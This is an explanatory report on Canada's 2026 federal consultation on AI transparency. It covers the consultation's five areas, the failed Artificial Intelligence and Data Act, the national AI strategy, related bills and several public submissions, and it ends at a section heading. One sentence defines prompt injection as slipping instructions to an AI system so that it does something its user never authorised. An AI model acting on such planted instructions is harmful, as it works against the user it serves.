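# Canada's 2026 public consultation on AI transparency

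## What the consultation asked and how it was run

From July 23 to September 23, 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and technology policy, asked the public what information people should get about artificial intelligence (AI). The consultation covered telling people when they are dealing with AI, whether AI made a picture or text they see, what a given system can and cannot do, and what has gone wrong with it. The government did not commit in advance to any law or other measure.

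Respondents could fill in an anonymous online survey or email comments. ISED said on its consultation page, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), that it would treat submissions as public documents and might post them online. It asked respondents to leave out personal or confidential information. It promised to review the feedback and publish a What We Heard report, a common federal name for a summary of responses. It also said it might use AI tools to help process the feedback, depending on the volume.

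In its news release, the Government of Canada (2026) sought views from a wide range of people and groups, including citizens, residents, businesses, researchers, civil society organisations, and First Nations, Inuit and Métis groups. An open survey like this can collect arguments and experiences, but it cannot measure public opinion because its respondents are self-selected.

Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, promoted the consultation with an AI-generated video in which Toronto's CN Tower takes off like a rocket. As The Canadian Press reported in *Human or AI bot?* (2026), he asked viewers whether they were interacting with AI or a real person, and whether AI had created what they saw. ISED's list of topics was much broader than those two questions.

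### Five areas and a recurring question

ISED's discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, covers five areas. The first, AI-generated content, is about how people can detect and identify text, images, sound and video that AI made or altered. The second, AI interaction, is about when people should know that they are talking to a machine, or that a machine helped to judge their job application. The third, information about AI systems, is about what companies disclose about a system's abilities, its limits and the data behind it. The fourth, AI incidents, is about how to track serious failures and attacks, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to an AI system to make it do something its user never authorised. The fifth, AI agents, is about how to trace the actions of systems that shop, book or send messages on a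 user's behalf.

All five parts of the paper have the same layout. ISED describes the problem, gives a case study, reviews what companies already do and what the law requires in Canada and abroad, and ends with four sets of questions. In each part, it asks which of the companies behind an AI product should provide the information, whether existing market practice and law are enough, and, if not, where the gaps are and what the government should do about them.

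A respondent can simply answer that existing practice and law are enough, which would give the government a reason to leave that area alone. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa wants the public's input on AI transparency rules*, noted on the day of the launch that Ottawa had not suggested any specific measures and that it accepted that developers and users might already be adopting systems and standards that deal with the problem.

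For those who do see a gap, ISED lists six kinds of action: regulation, guidance and codes of conduct, standards and technical solutions, research, literacy programmes and procurement requirements. They differ greatly in who has to comply. A law applies to everyone within its scope, but a voluntary code applies only to the companies that sign it. Canada has had such a code for advanced generative AI since 2023, and ISED describes it as unenforceable. Standards set a common method, for instance for recording a file's origin in the file itself, and an accredited body can certify that a company follows them. Research money could go to methods that do not yet work well, such as hidden signals that mark text as AI-generated, which are still brittle and easy to remove.

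Literacy programmes teach people to judge what they see, without placing requirements on companies. Government departments could use procurement by refusing to buy an AI product unless the supplier documents it. ISED expects an effective policy to combine several of these instruments, depending on the risk and the setting.

### Developers, deployers and users

The paper uses three terms throughout. Developers build AI models and systems. Deployers are organisations that put AI into the products, services or processes they offer or run. Users are the people and organisations that ultimately use the result.

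One company can be developer, deployer and user at once. OpenAI is the developer of the models behind ChatGPT, the deployer because it offers ChatGPT to the public as a finished product, and a user when its own employees use ChatGPT to draft a memo. If a bank builds one of these models into a chat window on its website, OpenAI is still the developer, but the bank is the deployer and the bank's customers are the users.

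The distinction matters because, as ISED points out, each organisation in the chain may have a limited view of what the others did. The bank knows what it allows its chatbot to promise a customer but may know little about the model's training data. OpenAI may not know how the bank introduces the chatbot to its customers. If a disclosure duty fell on the wrong company, that company would have to provide information it does not have.

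The terms also do not cover people who are affected by an AI system but do not build, run or use it, such as a job applicant whose application the system screens. The applicant may have more at stake than anyone else. ISED deals with such people under AI interaction, though it concedes that they may never interact with the system.

These people also need different information. A customer in a support chat may only need to know that the replies come from a machine. A worker whose performance an algorithm assesses needs to know which factors count and how to contest the outcome. A business about to buy an AI product benefits from technical documentation on how the developer built the system and how to operate it. According to ISED, regulators and auditors might need access to the system's design and outputs, and a record of who made which decisions about its performance. Researchers and civil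 society groups might want aggregate data on where organisations use AI and what harms are emerging.

No single notice could serve every audience. "You are chatting with an AI" would tell an auditor little, and few customers would read a long technical report before asking about a refund. A respondent who simply supported "more transparency" would have left ISED to work out who should give which information to whom, and when.

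### What ISED left open

ISED defines transparency broadly, as the availability of information about AI systems, and says that it will not address every risk. Polling and an earlier federal consultation had shown that Canadians worry about privacy, lost jobs, false information online and AI's environmental footprint. A label may help somebody recognise a fake video, for example, but it will not bring back a lost job. ISED suggests that different kinds of risk may call for different interventions. It expects transparency to support informed decisions and accountability, and to help identify where the government should intervene further. OpenMedia (2026), a digital rights group that took part in the consultation, likewise warned the government against treating disclosure as the default answer to every gap.

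In June 2026, the government committed to work on transparency in its national AI strategy, *AI for All*. According to ISED, that commitment "does not predetermine the outcomes", and the consultation will help inform whether any further action is needed. Solomon's language leaned more towards action. In the Government of Canada news release, he said Canadians "need to know" when AI has generated or altered content, and he expected the public to help shape "practical and effective transparency measures". This wording does not commit the government to a law, since a voluntary code or a literacy programme would also count as a measure. The government had already separately introduced two bills, C-34 on online safety and C-36 on privacy, that would create some transparency duties.

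The paper closes with four questions that apply to all the areas, including where transparency matters most and whether action in any area would be premature. Action on AI agents is the most likely to be premature, since ISED describes approaches to tracing them as being at an early stage and leaves open whether the government could add anything to the standards that industry is already developing.

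ISED also asks about consistency with provincial, territorial and foreign rules. Ontario already requires employers under its jurisdiction to disclose their use of AI in hiring, so a federal rule with a different definition of AI could leave a company writing two notices for the same software. Another question is how to design measures that can keep up with the technology. A rule written for the question-answering chatbots of 2022 could easily have missed today's agents, which also make purchases for their users.

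The remaining question is how any measure should treat small and medium-sized firms. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that in the second quarter of 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses reported having used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous 12 months, up from 12.2% a year earlier and 6.1% in 2024. The analysis is based on 9,251 responses from a sample of 21,105. Even among businesses with one to four employees, 19.9% had used AI, compared with 27.8% of those with 100 or more. A duty on every deployer would therefore apply to many firms that have no lawyer or compliance officer on staff.

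The headline figure is less informative about the uses that worry ISED most. Of the businesses that used AI in 2026, 28.2% used chatbots or virtual agents, or about 5% of all businesses. AI-based decision-making systems were used by 13.7% of AI users, up from 5.7% the year before. That is between 2% and 3% of all businesses. The survey question may also miss some cases. A manufacturer that used AI only to sort job applications might reasonably answer that it had not used AI to produce goods or deliver services.

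### What has become of the responses

By early December 2026, ISED had published neither the What We Heard report nor a count of responses, and it had given no publication date. Earlier consultations are only a rough guide to the timing. The government published its summary of the October 2025 consultation on the national AI strategy on February 2, 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). That was three months after the consultation ended. ISED took much longer to report on copyright and generative AI. That consultation closed in January 2024 and the report came out in February 2025, according to *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies* (Khan, 2025). Compared with either case, a ten-week wait is not unusual.

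The 2025 exercise also gives some idea of what "AI tools" might mean. More than 11,300 people took part and gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. In its French-language report, *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026), ISED wrote that it analysed the answers with survey software that picks out sentiment, keywords and topics, and with its own classification process. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, quoted the department's list of the language models it used "to read through the submissions and identify common themes": Cohere Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash.

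*Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, a commentary on the technology news site BetaKit, accepted that automation has a place when thousands of people respond, but called the chain of models opaque. It said that an analysis is trustworthy if outsiders can verify the method and trace the findings back to the data. The same criticism will apply to the report on the 2026 consultation if ISED processes the responses in the same way and readers again cannot check the work.

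The responses available so far are mainly those that respondents chose to publish themselves. Geist's submission, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), calls for a dedicated statute. OpenMedia wants, among other things, both visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content. The Canadian Bar Association prefers a proportionate, risk-based approach over labelling every use of AI, according to its magazine's summary, *Advancing AI transparency* (2026). All three responses come from people who work on law or digital policy. The anonymous survey responses are not yet public.

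## How federal AI policy led to the consultation, 2022 to 2026

The federal government has tried once to pass a general AI law. By late 2023, it had drafted clauses on four of the five areas that ISED opened for comment in 2026. The bill never became law, and the ministers who took office in 2025 chose to pursue several narrower bills instead.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

In June 2022, François-Philippe Champagne, then the minister responsible for ISED, introduced Bill C-27. It combined a new privacy law for businesses, a tribunal to hear appeals under that law, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have been Canada's first AI statute.

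According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, AIDA would have covered private companies that trade across provincial or national borders, but not federal institutions. Its main duties would have applied to "high-impact" systems. A company would have had to work out whether its system was high-impact, using criteria the government would set later by regulation. If it was, the company would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that its measures worked, and keep records.

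Two of the duties were about transparency. Anyone who offered or ran a high-impact system had to publish a plain-language description online of how people used it, what content or decisions it produced, and how the company was limiting the risks. The company responsible for the system also had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if the system's use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

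The minister could order an audit at the company's expense, make the company publish information about its compliance (though not confidential business information), and stop the use of a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that broke the rules risked a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

Champagne introduced the bill five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It contained no duty to tell people they were talking to a machine or to mark AI-generated content. It also defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. That definition would have been hard to apply to a flood of fake videos during an election.

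### The 2023 amendments

The House of Commons sent C-27 to its industry committee in April 2023, and Champagne gave the committee the full text of his proposed changes to AIDA that November (law firm Fasken, *Bill C-27*, 2023). In his covering letter, which came with ISED's guide to the amendments (2023), Champagne wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity.

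The new text listed seven classes of high-impact use: employment decisions, decisions about who gets a service and at what price, biometric identification, moderating and ranking online content, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing. It also added rules for general-purpose systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT.

One of the new clauses covered AI systems, such as chatbots, that a person could foreseeably mistake for a human. The company running such a system had to make sure it promptly told the person it was AI, whether or not the system was high-impact. The only exception was for consumer products, such as talking toys, with a prominent written notice on the product or its packaging.

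The company that first put a general-purpose system on the market had to make its "best efforts" to let the public identify the system's AI-generated content, either unaided or with free software. ISED chose this standard because watermarking, which places a signal in the content itself, was still being developed. The government could add firmer requirements by regulation as the techniques improved.

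The same company had to prepare a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks, and have a qualified third party assess its compliance before release. Developers of machine learning models for high-impact systems had to write a model card describing the model, so that companies building on it could meet their own obligations.

Operators of high-impact systems had to report serious harm, such as death or bodily injury, to a new AI and Data Commissioner. They also had to report near misses, in which only luck or outside intervention had prevented such harm. In either case, they had to stop running the system until it was fixed.

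The amendments had a specific clause for every area of the 2026 consultation except AI agents. ISED had also decided, on paper, who should be responsible, a question it put to the public again in 2026. The operator would have been responsible for the chatbot notice and the incident report, and the first supplier of a general-purpose system would have been responsible for making its output identifiable. These answers are a starting point for drafting, but they don't show that the rules would work, because Canada never tried them in practice.

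In his letter to the committee, Champagne warned that without AIDA, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years". That was an overstatement, since privacy, human rights and criminal law already applied to AI. But three years later, Canada still has no general AI statute.

### Why AIDA failed

Many critics objected to the way ISED had written the bill. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) point out in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that there was no public consultation on AIDA before Champagne introduced it. ISED later held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on C-27. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Toronto, used public records to count whom the government had consulted: 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups (BetaKit, *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*).

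Another objection was that ISED would both promote and regulate the AI industry. Under the original bill, the Commissioner was a senior official chosen by the minister, with only the powers the minister delegated. The 2023 amendments gave the Commissioner independent powers to investigate, but the post stayed inside ISED, and only the minister could order a company to fix a problem.

Brandusescu and Sieber also argue that both versions of AIDA left out workers' rights. That claim is too strong for Canadian employees, because the amended bill classed systems used for hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal as high-impact. The criticism applies better to people abroad who moderate content for AI companies, often in traumatic conditions.

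OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, a joint statement by organisations and individual experts, called AIDA "fundamentally broken". The signatories wanted Parliament to separate it from the rest of C-27 and send it back for public consultation and extensive redrafting.

None of these objections concerned telling people when they are dealing with AI, so AIDA's failure is weak evidence of how Parliament would treat a narrower transparency law.

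On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the prorogation of Parliament, which ended the session and killed every unfinished bill, including C-27, which had been with the committee for about 20 months. Brandusescu and Sieber attribute the bill's death to delays caused by its flaws. A better bill might well have passed sooner, but C-27 died when it did because of a leadership crisis that had little to do with AI.

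### A minister for AI

After the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In his first speech, that June, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and put more effort into the economic benefits of AI, according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). His regulatory focus would be privacy and data protection.

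Solomon gave two reasons for caution. He said that international attempts to constrain AI had not worked because neither the United States nor China wanted to accept limits, and he feared that badly judged rules could reduce Canada's productivity. The government would still regulate AI, but in steps, starting with privacy and data. He said C-27 was "not gone", though the government would have to re-examine it.

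He also ruled out holding "a consultation with 5,000 people", studying best practices abroad and then writing purely Canadian rules, a process he called a "waste of time". The government held two consultations on AI in the next 13 months, the first with more than 10,000 people. He seems to have objected mainly to Canada regulating alone. If so, he may be more open to transparency rules that match those of other countries than to rules unique to Canada.

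The industry was divided on regulation. BetaKit quoted an investment director at Scale AI, a federally funded industry group, who welcomed the shift from regulation to adoption. Mike Murchison, the chief executive of Ada, a Canadian company that sells AI customer service software, had argued for reintroducing C-27 with provisions to widen access to AI. He also wanted stricter transparency requirements for the government's own systems.

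### What the 2025 consultation showed about trust

The government consulted the public on a new AI strategy from October 1 to 31, 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as the largest consultation in the department's history, with over 11,300 respondents. Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people from business, universities and civil society, who delivered 32 reports.

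The questions were mostly about research, investment, skills and infrastructure. Only three of the 26 dealt directly with safe AI systems and public trust. Respondents called for clear disclosure of AI use, independent audits, certification standards that reflect a system's risk, and penalties for companies that break the rules. Many were deeply sceptical of generative AI. Task force members suggested trust labels for AI products and public dashboards to monitor how organisations use AI.

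ISED reported a "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance. It did not say how many people had asked for disclosure, or how many of those would accept a voluntary scheme. People who agree that transparency matters may still disagree about whether to fine a company for leaving a label off a photograph.

The respondents were also unrepresentative of the country. Of those who gave a location for their organisation, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. The public had only a month to respond, and Teresa Scassa, a law professor, pointed out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour those with time and resources.

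ISED's use of AI to sort the answers added some uncertainty. The department said its system put responses in the right category at least 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers would have been miscategorized. Those errors would hardly affect a broad conclusion, such as that people worry about privacy, but they could distort or hide a view that only a few hundred people expressed. ISED said human reviewers had checked the analysis and outside experts had suggested ways to look for meaningful minority opinions.

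BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, a separate keyword analysis, found that ethical harms were about as important to respondents as economic growth. ISED also described respondents as divided between optimism and scepticism. The consultation is good evidence that both experts and the public want transparency, but much weaker evidence of which transparency measures they want.

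### AI for All

Carney launched the AI for All strategy on June 4, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) promised new legislation, investments and programmes over five years. The strategy's main targets were $200 billion in additional growth, 250,000 new AI-related jobs, and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034.

The strategy treats trust as a condition for reaching those targets. The full text, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, describes low AI literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on wider use. It cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems and 44th for AI training and literacy. The strategy also reports that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society and 36% think it is harmful.

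The strategy's figures point to a different obstacle for businesses. Among firms that have not adopted AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they do not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. Watermarks on AI-generated videos are unlikely to change their minds. Transparency rules are therefore easier to justify as a way to protect the public than as a way to reach the 60% target.

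The strategy already includes several of the later consultation topics. It says that people need clear signals of safety and accountability, particularly ways to identify AI-generated content, ways to know when they are using an AI system, and monitoring and reporting of AI incidents. The commitment that follows is vague: Canada "will work on AI transparency", including "capabilities like watermarking of AI-generated content". The strategy is more definite about online safety and privacy, saying that Canada will "introduce" online safety laws and "modernize" consumer privacy legislation.

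The government will invest $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the previous government announced in November 2024. The money is for tracking emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". If the institute publishes its results, people could learn about a model from a source other than the company selling it, without any new disclosure law. However, the commitment does not include a power to make companies hand over their models for testing.

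The other is a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme, which would help people identify trustworthy AI products. It resembles the certification standards and trust labels proposed in 2025. The strategy's list of actions does not include the criteria for certification, the certifying body or a start date. If companies can choose whether to apply, a missing certificate could mean that a product failed or that nobody submitted it.

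*Canada's National AI Strategy*, a summary by CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, noted that the strategy does not mention a standalone AI law like AIDA. The summary called the certification programme and the watermarking proposal the strategy's two novel ideas for improving transparency. Seven weeks after the strategy's launch, ISED asked the public what the work on transparency should involve.

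### Several bills instead of one

By then, the government was addressing other parts of AI policy through separate bills, in line with Solomon's plan to regulate in steps. In its discussion paper, ISED describes the bills as a response to the most pressing AI-related issues.

Many of these issues fit into existing areas of law. Criminal law already dealt with intimate images shared without consent, election law with attempts to mislead voters, and privacy law with the use of personal data. Updating each of these laws is easier than writing one definition of AI that works for all of them.

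The failure of C-27 was probably also a factor. The bill combined AIDA with a privacy reform, so the government lost both when it died. With separate bills, a dispute about chatbots would not have to delay privacy law.

The table gives each bill's purpose and last confirmed stage. The descriptions of the first four bills draw on ISED and the Prime Minister of Canada.

| Bill | Purpose | Last confirmed stage |
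|---|---|---|
| C-34, Safe Social Media Act | Creates online safety duties for social media services and chatbots, including duties to protect children | In hearings at the House of Commons heritage committee, December 2026 |
| C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act | Strengthens protection of personal information and requires more openness about automated systems that use it to make significant decisions | Before Parliament, July 2026 |
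| C-16, Protecting Victims Act | Prohibits the distribution of non-consensual sexual deepfakes and raises penalties for sharing intimate images without consent | Introduced December 2025; passed by July 2026 |
| C-25, Strong and Free Elections Act | Addresses AI-enabled misinformation in elections | Passed by July 2026 |
| C-8, An Act respecting cyber security | Covers the security of telecommunications networks and of critical systems in sectors such as banking and energy | Introduced June 2025 |

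Bills C-34 and C-36 matter most for transparency. C-34 would require social media companies to label AI-generated content, but ISED acknowledges that this duty would not apply to the companies whose AI systems generate the content. C-34 also contains rules against chatbots that deceptively pose as humans. C-36 covers automated decisions about people. Neither bill is a general framework for documenting AI models or tracing the actions of AI agents.

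The two bills also use different terms, "synthetic content" in C-34 and "automated decision systems" in C-36. A company that runs a social network and uses software to screen job applicants would have to work with both, and any later transparency law could add a third set of definitions.

### Since submissions closed

Since September 23, the government has also been dealing with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The G7 countries have held talks on an AI safety organisation, and Solomon spoke about frontier AI in November.

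Neither has committed the government to transparency rules. In the strategy, ISED lists cooperation with frontier AI companies and international partners separately from the work on transparency. It says this cooperation is meant to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats, and the government could make progress on that without requiring any labels or notices.

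The G7 talks could still affect some of what ISED asked about. A joint safety organisation would probably need developers to tell it how they test their models and what has gone wrong with them. If the G7 countries agreed on what developers should report, Canada could adopt the same requirements, which would suit a minister who does not want to regulate alone. Such an agreement would be much less useful to a job applicant who wants to know whether software rejected her.

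The government's position on transparency has not changed since July, and it has not chosen any measures. Changes could come sooner through C-34, because the heritage committee can propose amendments to the bill's labelling and chatbot rules before it goes back to the House. The bill would then still need to pass the House and the Senate. C-27 also reached committee hearings, but it never passed.

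## Three views of what disclosure should achieve

On its consultation page, ISED gave three reasons for wanting more transparency: it could help people understand when they are dealing with AI, help businesses choose AI products, and give governments and other organisations information for policy and research. Each of these benefits depends on somebody being able to use the information. Much of the disagreement among respondents is about whether people can, and what the law should do for them if they can't.

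Geist wants AI law to start with disclosure and add stricter rules later if they prove necessary. OpenMedia thinks disclosure will achieve little unless people can also refuse AI and appeal its decisions, and the law bans some uses outright. The Canadian Bar Association (CBA) wants disclosure only where AI affects people's trust in what they see or puts their rights at stake.

None of these submissions measures public opinion. The 2025 consultation drew a much larger response, but OpenMedia (2026) told a Senate committee in April that ISED had not asked for identifying details, so nobody knew how many of the responses came from real Canadians.

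### Geist: disclosure as the foundation

Geist's proposal grew out of the reaction to a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, according to a summary of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. The company banned the account but did not contact the police because it had concluded that the activity did not meet its standard for doing so, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

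Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argued against a broader duty to report users. If the threshold were too low, police could investigate people over something they had typed in private. The duty would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage.

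For Geist, the lesson of Tumbler Ridge was that a minister had needed a meeting with executives to find out what OpenAI's policy was. The AI Transparency Act that he went on to propose has three parts:

- Companies would have to publish their policies on user safety, including the standards they use to decide when to do more than flag content or ban an account.
- They would have to disclose which works are in the training data of their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Creators could then ask for their work to be removed.
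- They would have to report every year on demands from governments and the police.

The first part probably would not have changed OpenAI's decision in 2025, since the company judged the account by a standard it already had. But if that standard had been public, legislators and safety experts could have challenged it before the shooting. If the published standards turn out to be too strict, Geist also wants the government to help develop uniform requirements that better balance safety and privacy. A dangerous user could learn from a very detailed policy what to avoid writing. A company could reduce that risk by publishing its threshold for calling the police while keeping its detection methods secret.

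Geist opposes heavier rules partly because he is wary of haste. In *Setting Canada’s AI Policy Priorities*, Geist (2026) told the House of Commons industry committee in March that pressure to do something quickly was "understandable but risky", and described Bill C-27 as a product of that pressure. He argued that the bill largely copied the European Union's approach of setting stricter duties for riskier systems, which had failed to win broad support around the world, and that reviving it could make Canada less competitive in AI.

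The comparison with Europe is weak evidence, because a law can protect people well even if few other countries copy it. In *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge*, Geist (2026) gave the Senate transport and communications committee a better reason, that disclosure avoids "locking in rules that may not fit a fast-moving landscape". A duty to publish the current safety policy still works when the product changes, whereas a statutory list of high-risk uses may need amending each time companies find a new use for AI.

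Geist also thought that extending online safety law to chatbots would damage privacy. The government's earlier Online Harms Act, which never passed, exempted private messages and did not require companies to monitor their services proactively. He argued that applying it to chatbot conversations would have meant gutting those protections. The government has since included chatbots in Bill C-34.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same shooting and wanted online safety law to cover chatbots. It also pointed to January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Its reason was that in both cases American companies made the safety decisions alone, and no Canadian regulator had the power to examine those decisions or hold the companies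 to account.

Grok is the harder case for Geist. A published policy lets outsiders criticise a company, but a company that can tolerate the criticism may carry on. Someone whose image Grok had altered would have needed the company to stop, and the AI Transparency Act cannot force it to. That would have to be done through other laws, such as the ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes in Bill C-16.

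Geist does not expect disclosure to replace those other laws. In both appearances, he also asked Parliament to modernise privacy law. The reform he described to senators would include "inference auditing", meaning checks on what an AI system can work out about a person from harmless fragments of information. In his submission to ISED, he calls transparency "the most practical and broadly supported foundation for AI regulation". He does not expect the privacy bill, C-36, to improve transparency about automated decisions before 2030.

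### Reports on government demands for user data

The third part of the Act concerns government conduct, which none of ISED's five areas covers directly. AI companies hold information that the police may want, and few people outside the companies and the police know how often the police ask for it.

Some of that information is very personal. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups that works on privacy and free expression. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, explained there that an AI company may keep a user's prompts, whole conversations, and its own inferences about the user. People sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. AI agents can add to this information because users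 may give them access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords.

A company that deletes conversations quickly, or stores them in a form that it cannot link to a particular person, has much less to hand over to a government. But companies use stored conversations to improve accuracy, personalise answers and investigate abuse. Participants in the discussion that Abdalla summarised saw a trade-off between those uses and privacy.

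The police can also search in reverse, giving the company a prompt and asking who typed it, instead of naming a person and asking for their records. Abdalla described an American child safety case in which an anonymous suspect shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover FBI officer, and the government used them to seek the suspect's identity. Abdalla considered the request appropriately narrow and said it had helped to solve the case, but warned that governments could misuse the technique without proper safeguards. For example, a government could use it to identify everyone who had asked a chatbot how to organise a protest.

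Large internet companies have voluntarily published counts of government requests for more than a decade. A statute would make the practice compulsory for AI companies and could require them all to count the same way. Geist has described the contents of the reports in slightly different terms. In his March article, he asked for aggregated numbers of "disclosures to government or law enforcement". A month later, he spoke to senators of demands "targeting users or content". The summary of his September submission refers to demands for user data.

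The choice of words would affect what the public learns. If OpenAI had chosen to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, it would have made a disclosure without receiving a demand. A report limited to demands would leave that warning out, even though the Canadian debate began over warnings of this kind. An order to stop a chatbot from discussing some subject would be a demand about content and might involve no user data. A complete report would count demands for data, demands about content, and disclosures that the company chose to make.

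Reverse searches also need a separate count, because one order could require a company to search the conversations of millions of people but would add only one to the total. Reporting how many accounts the company searched and how many it identified to the police would be more informative.

Even in a good report, yearly totals can't show whether a particular demand was lawful, and a company might have to delay publishing small numbers or group them to avoid exposing an investigation. But the totals can show a trend, and a sudden rise would give Parliament or the Privacy Commissioner a reason to ask questions. This scrutiny could matter more if the police gain new powers. *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, warned that proposals made after Tumbler Ridge could bring private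 AI conversations under state surveillance. It raised similar concerns about Bill C-22, which it said would expand the state's access to people's data.

Reporting the number of government demands is probably the easiest part of Geist's Act to justify. Companies have to process each demand anyway, so counting them should take little extra work, and the totals reveal nothing about how a model works. The counts would help the public oversee the state, but they would do little for someone who wants to know whether a video is real.

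### OpenMedia: disclosure with the power to act on it

OpenMedia also wants more disclosure, including labels on AI-generated content, but it argued in its submission that transparency helps people make informed decisions only if they have meaningful choices. It compared AI with Canadian telecommunications, which it called one of the most consolidated markets in the world, and said that a handful of large companies were coming to dominate digital services in the same way.

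Suppose a phone company tells a customer that an AI system now handles all complaints. The customer can switch if a competitor still employs people to do this, but if every carrier in the area uses AI, the customer knows about the AI system and still has to deal with it.

OpenMedia asks for "mandated personal control" as well as disclosure. People would have a regulated right to consent to the use of AI or refuse it. They could also contest an AI system's decision and appeal to a human. AI products would need consumer-friendly features that outsiders could audit, because rising switching costs make it harder for customers to leave.

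Some of these rights would solve the problem better than others. Consent is open to the same objection as disclosure, because if every large employer screens applications with AI, a job seeker who refuses may not get a job. A right to refuse works only if the employer must also offer another way to apply. A right to appeal is more useful here because it doesn't depend on having another employer to turn to. But the reviewer needs the time and authority to change the result, and reviews would cost employers money.

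Some uses of AI may be too harmful to leave to individual choice. For these, OpenMedia wants rules that apply before a product reaches the public, with duties that rise with the risk and a ban on clearly harmful and manipulative behaviour. ICLMG (2026), a coalition of civil liberties groups, explained how such tiers could work in its submission to the People's Consultation on AI, which civil society ran separately. Under this scheme, the law would ban systems whose risk to rights could not be adequately reduced. High-risk systems would need substantial assessment before use, and limited-risk systems would still have to meet transparency and user consent requirements. The government could add categories by regulation, which partly answers Geist's worry that rules will go out of date.

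According to the openparliament.ca transcript of the earlier hearings on AIDA, a witness said that transparency reports were very useful to policymakers, researchers and journalists, who understand the systems. The witness still preferred bans, arguing that ordinary people were better off if the law kept dangerous systems off the market.

That testimony also qualifies OpenMedia's premise. Disclosure can help people who have no alternative if someone else acts on it for them. A rejected job applicant may be unable to avoid AI screening, but if she knows AI was used, she can complain to a human rights commission, and a journalist can investigate whether the software rejects some groups more often. OpenMedia's argument is therefore stronger for notices to individual consumers than for information that reaches regulators, researchers and the press.

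Several other organisations have taken similar positions outside this consultation. CIPPIC, a public interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, takes a position between those of Geist and OpenMedia. It wants transparency legislation and, like Geist, would make companies disclose their policies on account bans and police reporting. But it also wants individual rights, redress and civil liability for harm caused by AI. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) is closer to OpenMedia. In a statement published by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), CUPE's president, Mark Hancock, called for "strong laws and regulations to protect workers, the public and the environment".

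The environment also came up in OpenMedia's own work. Its submission to ISED drew on an August 2025 survey of its supporters. After the survey, OpenMedia complained that the government's questions on its AI strategy had left out the issues Canadians most wanted addressed, which it listed as human rights, privacy, environmental impacts and democratic integrity. A survey of a digital rights group's supporters can't establish what Canadians in general want, but it helps explain why OpenMedia regards a consultation on transparency alone as too narrow.

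Canadian privacy law already requires more than openness. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, told a House of Commons committee studying algorithmic pricing that companies must be open about how they will use personal information, obtain meaningful consent, and have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information*, 2026). A shop that used a customer's personal data to set her price could not satisfy the law just by telling her.

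The existing law that Dufresne described is closer to OpenMedia's view than to disclosure alone, but he did not endorse OpenMedia's proposals by describing it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy* (2025) opened with aims that all sides could accept, including public trust and innovation.

### The Canadian Bar Association: disclosure in proportion

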